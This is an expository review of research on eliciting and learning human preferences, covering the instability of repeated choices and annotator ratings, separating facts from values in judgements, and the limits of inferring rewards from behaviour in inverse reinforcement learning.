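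How close the choice was explains more of the instability. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. People were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close, with a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs. Part of that correlation comes from the method, because the estimates also used the repeated answers, and changing an answer on a pair brings its two estimated scores closer. A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and the harder pairs were still less stable. Its 404 participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

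Someone who is indifferent between two nearly equal patients can pick a different one each day and still follow the same rule, so this wavering could be harmless. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice matters to the patients. Close calls are also the answers a system most needs, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's whole way of deciding had changed. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, then used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. That difference is surprisingly small, but much of the gap from 100% comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models of the same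 simulated participant, who followed one fixed rule, agreed on just 88.6% of pairs.

The participants were laypeople deciding about invented patients, with nothing at stake for themselves. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or might be inconsistent about different things.

### Does practice settle people's preferences?

After failing to remove preference reversals, Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through experience. On this account, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first, then more consistently with practice and real consequences. On the constructed view, practice should instead make people consistent within one method of asking, without making their answers agree across methods. The student who priced the long shot higher three times, after practice rounds and with money at stake, fits the constructed view better, though three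 repeats are not much practice.

The kidney experiments give Plott's account some support. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how much their estimated decision rule changed between sessions. People with stable answers tended to simplify over time, relying more on the feature they considered most important. Their preferences may have settled, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. People with unstable answers kept weighing many features, and 153 of the 404 participants had both unstable answers and a rule that kept changing. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why somebody changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. However, choice blindness means that people can also give reasons for answers they never gave.

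The sessions were at most two weeks apart, so these experiments reveal little about slower changes. Over months or years, people might answer differently because they have changed their minds, and a good measure should detect that.

### Ratings of AI answers

Annotators rarely see the same comparison twice, so there is less evidence about the answers that train chatbots. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one small test. Participants compared pairs of answers to requests they had once made to ChatGPT, where one answer used personal details about them and the other didn't. Ten people came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only ten people, the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower.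 Still, the overall rate is well below Koriat's 97% for everyday choices, and stronger preferences were again more stable.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studied how similar different AI models' answers are, found much steadier judgements. Annotators rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Describing how two answers differ may be easier to do consistently than saying which one is better, but the two studies used different participants and measures that can't be directly compared.

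*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest case that annotators' answers often aren't preferences. It builds on survey research from the 1960s, in which people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The political scientist Philip Converse called such responses *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. To look for them in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases where one person had rated very similar items. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

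Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. These rates include reasonable differences as well as self-contradictions, because the search matched items by the request, and a person can consistently give different scores to different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs also had the same answer from the chatbot.

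The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer from the same model to the same request, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | Their explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to give a score | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
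| Constructed preference | The person weighed different considerations each time | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person had a real view that was still forming | 1 | 63 and 85 for a chatbot agreeing with a political statement |

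The sorting relies on the researchers' judgement about what a person could plausibly care about, and they acknowledge that different types can produce identical scores. Inattention is a simpler explanation for some cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that these inconsistencies vary with the wording and content of the request. This is a reasonable reply for the dataset as a whole, but it is less convincing for the greeting, where someone who is careful elsewhere might give any score because the choice doesn't seem to matter.

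Of the 44 contradictions, 26 involve small talk or requests for factual information, and only four involve contested values. This shows that a correct answer to a factual request can get an unstable rating. The rater is judging how good the answer is, which is a mixed question even when the facts are clear. The counts don't show that ratings on contested values are steadier, because there is no count of how often people rated each kind of content the same way twice.

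PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding flaws in software, but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these large differences as a sign of constructed preferences. But a person who knows little about reactors may not realise that the two technical descriptions mean the same thing, in which case the cause would be a gap in knowledge rather than an unstable value.

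Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of requests, removing the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. In a simulation in their appendix with five annotators per request, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

This ranking of annotators is based on how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and not on repeated questions. The researchers divided that variance by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same person's ratings. Someone who separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme can get a high ratio without contradicting themselves. The annotators with low ratios also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so keeping only them removes many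 of the more lenient people. The 18.6% is therefore good evidence that the labels depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but it doesn't reliably measure how many labels are based on unstable answers.

Comparing fact and value questions directly would mean asking the same people both kinds several times, with the questions matched for difficulty. None of these studies did this. Matching matters because people probably waver on close calls about facts as well as values. For example, someone who is 55% sure that absinthe is a liqueur might well answer differently next week.

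### Predicting what one will enjoy

Even a steady answer about what someone wants can rest on a wrong prediction about how getting it will feel. Psychologists call predictions about future feelings *affective forecasts*. In 2003 Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied students at an American university that assigned them to houses by lottery. Before the draw, students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one. A year later, the happiness they reported hardly depended on which house they had got. The lottery makes this strong evidence, since the students in the desirable houses had not chosen or earned them.

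Part of the error may come from the way researchers ask. In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues argued that people who predict how happy an event will make them are thinking about their feelings towards that event, but researchers later ask them how happy they are in general. When both questions referred clearly to the event, the predictions were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert maintained that people do overestimate how much events affect their feelings. Researchers still dispute the size of the error, but there is good evidence that it exists in some settings.

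A patient may wrongly imagine that a treatment's side effects would be unbearable. Reports from people who have lived with those side effects could expose this mistake, but asking the patient the same question again would not.

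## Can a judgement be split into facts and values and put back together?

People can often split a judgement into questions of fact and questions of value, answer them separately and combine the answers into a sensible decision. This works best when the facts are measurements or probabilities. It works badly when people have to say yes or no to whether a vague description fits, because their answers depend on whether they are describing something or condemning it.

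### Multiplying the parts

*Decision analysis*, a set of methods that Howard Raiffa, Ronald Howard and others developed in the 1960s, breaks hard choices into parts. The analyst asks how probable each outcome is and, separately, for its *utility*, a number for how much the person wants it. For each option, the analyst multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results, then recommends the option with the highest total.

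In the treatment example, the doctor can take *p* from hospital records. To find *u*, the doctor can describe an imaginary drug with the same side effects and ask how high the chance of a cure would have to be before the patient would take it. If the patient says 30%, then 0.3 × *u* = 3, so a cure is worth 10 to them. Because the question is about a hypothetical probability, a mistaken belief about the real drug can't affect the answer. The doctor can then combine this value with the real drug's chance of working.

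The value of *u* still depends on how the doctor asks, and a patient might neglect the stated odds, as one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did when pricing a bet.

A formula for combining the parts has the advantage of applying the same weights every time. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed experiments in which pairs of people learned to weigh the same clues differently and then had to agree on answers. Their weights became more alike as they worked together, but they kept disagreeing, mostly because they applied their new weights inconsistently.

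### The Denver police bullets

The best-known attempt to split a public dispute in this way began in 1974, when the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. The department said hollow-point bullets flatten on impact, which makes them better at stopping someone from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued about which bullet was better, a question that mixes facts and values.

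Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe how the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the facts from the values in work published in *Science* in 1976. Hammond and Adelman thought that the policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and that the ballistics experts were making policy badly. They learned from the policy makers that three things mattered about a bullet: how well it stops a person from firing back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each scale. Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with equal weight and found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three scales. The police and the city council accepted it.

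Because the new bullet was better on every scale, any set of positive weights would have ranked it above the old one. The study shows that splitting a question can uncover an option both sides can accept, but it is a weak test of whether the weights were right. Equal weights are also not entirely neutral. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, so counting both came close to counting one concern twice.

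### Do the facts and the rule add up to the verdict?

Rules of conduct look even easier to split. If a dress code forbids short skirts, someone can check whether a skirt is short, and the rule then determines whether it is allowed. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether a rule has been broken. They invented four rules, each broken by any one of three features.

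| Rule | Features that break it | Extra violations when people judged only the features |
|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
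| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each rule, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one of the features. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group did not see the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone said yes to any of the three features. Another group read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then marked which features justified their verdict. Twenty people from each group judged each item, giving 40,000 judgements per group for each rule.

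Under all four rules, the people who judged only the features gave answers that implied a higher share of violations than the people who gave verdicts found. The shares would have been the same if a verdict were just the facts plus the rule. For 11 of the 12 features, the people who judged only the features were also more likely to report that the feature was present.

The groups gave significantly different answers on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could produce the figure for comments, since a test at the usual 5% level can give a false positive one time in twenty. The groups differed more often on harder cases, with significant differences on 63% of the meals where at least 20% of the feature-based labels went against the majority.

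Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each set of labels, using an image classifier for the photographs and a language model for the comments. They tested the models on new items, with people's direct verdicts as the standard. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, switching from verdict labels to feature labels harmed performance as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

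These figures assume the direct verdicts are correct. Someone who thought the rule should apply whenever a feature is present could argue from the same results that the people giving verdicts were too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that an automated system of this kind is meant to reproduce the judgements people reach, so the direct verdict is the natural target. Either way, a developer who wants one kind of answer and collects the other will get a model that makes systematic mistakes.

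### Why people describe more violations than they condemn

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If someone wrongly says yes to each of three features one time in ten, and the mistakes are independent, they will report at least one feature in 27% of cases that have none (1 − 0.9³). A person who gives a single verdict has only one chance to make that mistake. But this doesn't explain why people also reported the individual features more often when they weren't giving a verdict.

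Another possibility is that the people giving verdicts knew more about the situation. "High skin exposure" might mean one thing at a party and another in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group about the features and told them the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes. This group's answers still implied significantly different verdicts from those that people gave directly. For meals and dogs, mentioning the setting made no significant difference to the average. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. On a sample of items, the researchers also tried asking about "compliance" instead of "violation", and asking for the verdict after the features instead of before. Neither change had a significant effect.

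Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people demand more certainty before they condemn. A wrong description is only a mistake about the world, but a wrong verdict might harm somebody. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability *q* that a skirt counts as short. If the cost of condemning an innocent person is *C* and the cost of missing a violation is *M*, they should condemn only when

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

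This has the same form as the threshold for treating a patient. The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 75% if condemning an innocent person is three times as bad as the other mistake. At the 75% threshold, someone who puts *q* at 60% will say that the skirt is short but doesn't break the rule, without having changed their mind about the skirt.

On this account, the experiment is evidence only against splitting a judgement into yes-or-no answers. To answer yes, people must decide how much certainty is enough, and that decision depends on values. If they gave their certainty as a percentage instead, a developer could apply the stricter threshold afterwards. This explanation fits the finding that disagreements were concentrated among hard cases, because clear violations exceed both thresholds. But it remains untested, since Balagopalan and colleagues collected only yes-or-no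 answers. Asking both groups for percentages would test it. If the percentages matched, only the threshold would have moved; if they differed, the prospect of condemning someone would have changed what people saw or what they took "short" to mean.

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem since the 1950s. Richard Rudner claimed that scientists must make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses and can instead report a probability, leaving the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for that number is good enough. The objection is sound, but a small error in a reported probability usually does less damage than a yes-or-no answer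 with a hidden threshold.

Asking for a probability can also change the verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the chance that the person committed the crime. Jurors who had just written down 80% may have noticed that this left a lot of room for doubt. If so, splitting the question made them apply the standard of proof more carefully, and the change in verdicts is a reason to split it.

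### When values change the factual answers

Splitting would be less useful if people's values changed what they believe about the facts. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table was about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns:

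| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the table is evidence for the ban. Many people look only at the larger numbers, such as 223 against 75, and conclude the opposite. Other participants saw the table with its column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer, or saw the same numbers presented as results for a skin cream.

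Overall, 59% of people answered wrongly. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream, but on the gun ban they did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues found that this gap was larger among people who were good with numbers. In their statistical model, people who scored high on a numeracy test were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it supported their side, compared with 25 points for people who scored low. They concluded that people use their skill selectively, working through the numbers only when the easy answer is unwelcome.

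The effect of politics has held up better than the effect of numerical skill. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and most of this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for what people already believed about the topic. People who were good with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited their politics, and their gap was no larger than other people's. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, studied 1,000 adults and found that numerical skill increased the bias when they grouped people by their earlier opinion on the question, but not when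 they grouped them by political identity. The 2023 study is better evidence about Americans in general because its sample was larger and more representative, and it suggests a modest bias that numerical skill neither removes nor worsens.

Because these questions have correct answers, researchers can measure the bias. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked Germans whether claims about climate and migration were true. Some correct answers suited the left (Arctic summer ice has shrunk) and others suited the right (building an electric car takes more energy than building one with a combustion engine). A person who does much better on one set than the other is biased, however much they know overall. The bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so choosing well-informed people would not be enough to avoid it.

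Presenting the facts better can help. When Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as coloured lines of equal length, so that people could compare the proportions by eye, accuracy was 75% higher than with tables, and it improved whether the data supported or contradicted people's politics. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), people had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Those who were good with numbers were then more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

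This bias is a reason to be careful with the factual half of a split question, but asking only the mixed question doesn't avoid it. Someone who misreads the table about the gun ban will probably carry the mistake into their opinion of the ban, where nobody can check it against the numbers.

### Words that describe and judge at once

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a deeper objection in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Calling a teacher cruel criticises the teacher, but a historian can also use the word to explain why a king's subjects rebelled. Philosophers call such words *thick* terms because they describe and evaluate at once. Putnam rejected the idea that "cruel" can be split into "causing deep suffering" plus disapproval. Surgery before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, yet the surgeons were not usually cruel, while someone who deliberately leads a gifted young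 person astray may be very cruel without causing obvious pain. Putnam argued that we can't tell which acts are cruel without sharing some of the concerns that make cruelty bad.

If Putnam is right, a question can look factual and still ask for a value judgement. Several features in Balagopalan and colleagues' rules are like this, including "obscene" and "well groomed". The researchers say that these questions lack objectively correct answers. Even the Denver experts had to decide which injuries count as serious. In such cases, the probability *q* in the threshold formula is hard to interpret. A 60% chance that a skirt is short might mean that 60% of people would call it short, but it can't mean that measuring the skirt would settle whether it is short.

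The best reply is that splitting a particular decision doesn't require a definition of cruelty that works in every case. Someone judging a surgeon can ask how much pain the patient felt, whether the surgeon could have prevented it, and what would have happened without the operation. People with different values can check the answers and then decide how bad the act was. Similarly, an apartment building can replace "large" with "over 20 kilograms", which anyone can check with a scale.

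This reply doesn't refute Putnam's main point. Choosing 20 kilograms instead of 30 is a value judgement, as is deciding that weight matters and noise doesn't. But the people who write the rule can make those judgements once, in public, instead of leaving each annotator to make them privately for every dog. Putnam would not necessarily disagree, since he rejected an absolute gulf between facts and values but accepted that distinguishing them is useful for some purposes. This approach doesn't suit every question. It's hard to name a set of measurements that could replace "Is this poem sentimental?" without losing what the reader wanted to know.

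### Scoring one criterion at a time

Developers of language models use a simpler kind of splitting when they ask annotators to score answers on separate criteria, such as clarity or logic, before saying which answer is better overall. Each criterion usually still mixes facts and values, but it is narrower than "better". In two experiments, scoring the criteria first made annotators agree more often.

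In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) divided 200 pairs of AI-written texts into two sets. In one set, three annotators chose the better text in each pair directly. In the other, they first scored each text for expressiveness, readability, richness of content, logic and whether it did what the user wanted. They agreed more often on the separate criteria than on the direct choices, and scoring the criteria first also raised agreement on the overall choice. With only three annotators and different texts in each set, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

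*LMUnit* (2024) reports a much larger effect. It measures agreement between annotators with *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.04 among annotators who compared answers directly and 0.52 among those who first answered a list of specific questions about each answer.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgements. Annotators who use the same list of criteria may agree because they took their priorities from it. Such agreement is useful if the developer has already decided what a good answer is, but it hides real differences in taste if the aim is to find out what people want. A fairer test would let annotators weight the criteria themselves, then check whether they still agree more about the facts.

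Separate scores can also miss differences that people notice in the whole answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers prepared at different levels of quality. When annotators compared whole answers, they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. When they scored individual criteria, the better and worse answers got the same score in about three quarters of comparisons. These ties show how much a coarse scale can miss, but they don't prove that criteria work worse overall, because many small differences could still add up to a clear total.

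How well the criteria add up to the overall choice depends on the task and the person. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), people compared speech samples on five criteria and also chose the better one overall. Adding up the five judgements with equal weights predicted most of the majority choices. A model that could weight the criteria separately was right 92.1% of the time, no better than the equal-weight sum. On a set of English–Spanish comparisons, where annotators agreed less, the equal-weight sum was right 82.6% of the time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared experts' overall rankings of AI-written answers with the same experts' scores on separate criteria, and found that the match varied substantially between experts. An expert whose ranking doesn't follow from their own scores may care about something missing from the criteria, or may be applying their weights inconsistently.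 Asking them to explain particular mismatches could help to tell which.

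## Can choices alone reveal what a person believes and what they want?

Choices alone can't separate what people believe from what they want, however many choices a learner sees. The learner also has to assume something about how the person decides. In the treatment example, where the harm from side effects is 3, a refusal can come from a well-informed patient who knows that the drug works nine times in ten but values a cure at only 3. It can also come from a misinformed patient who values a cure at 10 but thinks the drug works one time in five. The well-informed patient is right to refuse, but the misinformed one needs to learn the drug's true success rate and would then accept, since 0.9 × 10 is 9, which is more than 3.

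Watching more decisions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the doctor offers a series of drugs and truthfully states the chance *p* that each one works. A trusting patient values a cure at 5 and believes the doctor. A sceptical patient values a cure at 10 but thinks doctors exaggerate, and halves every figure. The trusting patient accepts when 5 × *p* > 3, and the sceptical patient accepts when 10 × *p*/2 > 3, so both accept only the drugs that work more than 60% of the time. The trusting patient's choices are all correct, but the sceptical patient makes a mistake whenever they refuse a drug that works between 30% and 60% of the time.

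### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a learner that knows exactly what someone believes can't always work out what they want. The condition for optimal behaviour that Ng and Russell derived in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows why. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the proof for rewards that depend only on the current state. The value of an action is the reward of the current state plus the expected future reward, *V*, of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possibilities. The current state's reward is the same whatever the person does next, so it drops out of the comparison. The person's action is therefore optimal if, for every alternative,

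average *V* after the chosen action ≥ average *V* after the alternative.

Any reward that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ng and Russell got a more useful answer by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This gives the learner a single answer, but it isn't evidence that the person has that reward.

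Some of the alternatives are much less obvious than zero. In 1999 Ng and colleagues described *potential shaping*, a way to change a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It uses a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance of living long enough to enjoy the reward. To shape a reward, choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, known as its potential, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ to

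*R*′(*s*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later. Over the whole future, the total changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can affect, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose a patient is either ill or well. A drug always works within a year, and a patient who recovers stays well. A healthy year is worth 1, a year of illness is worth 0, taking the drug subtracts 3, and γ is 0.9. Being well from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking the drug is therefore worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, so the patient accepts. Now suppose "ill" has a potential of 0 and "well" has a potential of 10.

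| What happens in the year | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| The patient stays ill | 0 | 0 |
| The patient takes the drug | −3 | −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 |
| The patient stays well | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the patient enjoys taking the drug and doesn't care about being well. Taking it is still worth 6 in total, so the patient makes the same choice. The chess player who captures a queen in order to win raises the same difficulty.

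Cao and colleagues count how much information is missing. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* rewards to find. The person's behaviour supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one. That leaves one unknown for each state, and they prove that these unknowns are the values of *V*. A learner that knew *V* could calculate the reward exactly. But the behaviour fits any *V*, so the learner can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much comes from what the person expects later.

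### When the ambiguity causes mistakes

The same choices can fit more than one reward, and whether this matters depends on what the learner does with the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible under three common assumptions about how people choose. The simplest is that people always choose optimally. The second is that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total reward expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The third, *maximum entropy*, is that people seek reward but also get a bonus for varying their actions, which leads to a similar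 formula.

Occasional mistakes help the learner, because their frequency shows how strongly a person prefers one option. With β = 1, the misinformed patient in the opening example would accept 27% of the time and the well-informed one 43%, so a doctor who could repeat the offer many times could tell them apart. But the acceptance rate reveals only the product *p* × *u*. A patient who believes the drug works half the time and values a cure at 4 would accept just as often as the misinformed patient, who believes it works one time in five and values a cure at 10.

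Skalse and Abate found that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy behaviour leave only two sources of ambiguity about the reward. One is potential shaping, and the other, which they call *redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a drug works half the time. One patient gains 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, while another gains nothing if it works and 10 if it fails. Both gain 5 on average, so they make the same choices about this drug, and those choices can't rule out the absurd possibility that a patient hopes it fails.

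In the table, an environment means the dynamics together with the discount factor.

| Assumption about the person | Rewards that produce the same behaviour | In the same environment | In a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the best actions, and all of them if several tie | Any that make the same actions best | The learner finds an optimal policy but may misrank the others | No guarantee |
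| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by shaping or redistribution | The learner ranks every policy correctly | No guarantee |
| Maximum-entropy | Those that differ by shaping or redistribution | The learner ranks every policy correctly | No guarantee |

If the environment changes and a better version of the drug works nine times in ten, the real patient, who wants a cure, now gains 9 on average and should accept it, while the imaginary patient, who wants the drug to fail, gains 1 and should refuse. A learner that had mistaken the real patient for the imaginary one would withhold a drug that the real patient wants.

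A change in the discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose a frail patient has a 50% chance of surviving each year, so γ is 0.5. If this patient wants the same things as the original patient, being well is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. The drug is worth −3 + 0.5 × 2 = −2, so the patient should refuse it. A learner with the shaped reward would still value the drug at 6 and recommend it.

Skalse and Abate prove that after even a slight change in the dynamics, two rewards that agreed perfectly in the old environment can be as far apart as their measure allows. This is a worst case, since the proof allows rewards as strange as one for a drug failing. They point out that a learner can avoid some of these problems by considering only certain kinds of reward, provided the person's real reward is of that kind.

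### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

So far the learner has been given the rule by which people turn rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that rule. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes false beliefs, biases and limits on how far ahead the person thinks. The learner in their proof is given what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add no information.

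For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward. One example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward unless we make assumptions about the planner.

When many explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Their proof has three steps:

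1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also provide a way to generate it, by running the planner on the reward. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to build an absurd explanation. For example, the person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Or they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, which makes every action perfectly rational. Or they get −1 for whatever they do and always choose the worst action available.
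3. All these explanations are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible one, and a preference for simplicity gives no good reason to reject them.

We can alter any sensible explanation in a similar way, by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a patient who takes a drug wants to recover, or wants to stay ill but acts against that goal.

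Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation would be more complex than the absurd ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main argument doesn't need it, because simplicity can't pick out the right explanation even if the absurd ones are only equally simple.

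The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is one symbol long, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and find that these don't rule out the absurd explanations either.

They give an example in which the same choice could come from different beliefs and wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand could beat hers. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, so they will show their cards and the better hand will win the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Seeing how she plays when she knows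 Bob's cards would help reveal what she wants, because it would be clear who she believes will win.

People infer each other's wants from behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they reason, and that they didn't get these from observation alone. A learner could also use such assumptions, for instance that people usually try to get what they want, which would rule out the possibility that a patient always does the opposite.

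This assumption wouldn't distinguish the trusting patient who values a cure at 5 from the sceptical one who values it at 10. Both are trying to get well, and both explanations are ordinary. This ambiguity is a more serious problem for preference learning than the absurd explanations are, because common sense doesn't resolve it.

### Watching people in several environments

One remedy is to observe people's choices under different conditions. In the drug example, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same choice when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.5 a patient with the original reward refuses the drug and a patient with the shaped reward accepts it. Observing a patient's choices at both values of γ would show which reward is right.

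Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this for maximum-entropy behaviour. If the learner sees how people with the same reward behave in two sufficiently different environments, it can work out the reward for every state and action, except for a constant added to all of them, which never changes a choice. The environments can differ in their dynamics or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potential shaping. Each environment allows its own set of shaped rewards, and the reward remains ambiguous if some non-trivial shaping fits both environments.

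In practice, the environments should differ by more than the minimum. A learner can only estimate how people behave, and Cao and colleagues note that the calculation can be unstable. If two environments are almost alike, a small error in the estimated behaviour can become a large error in the reward.

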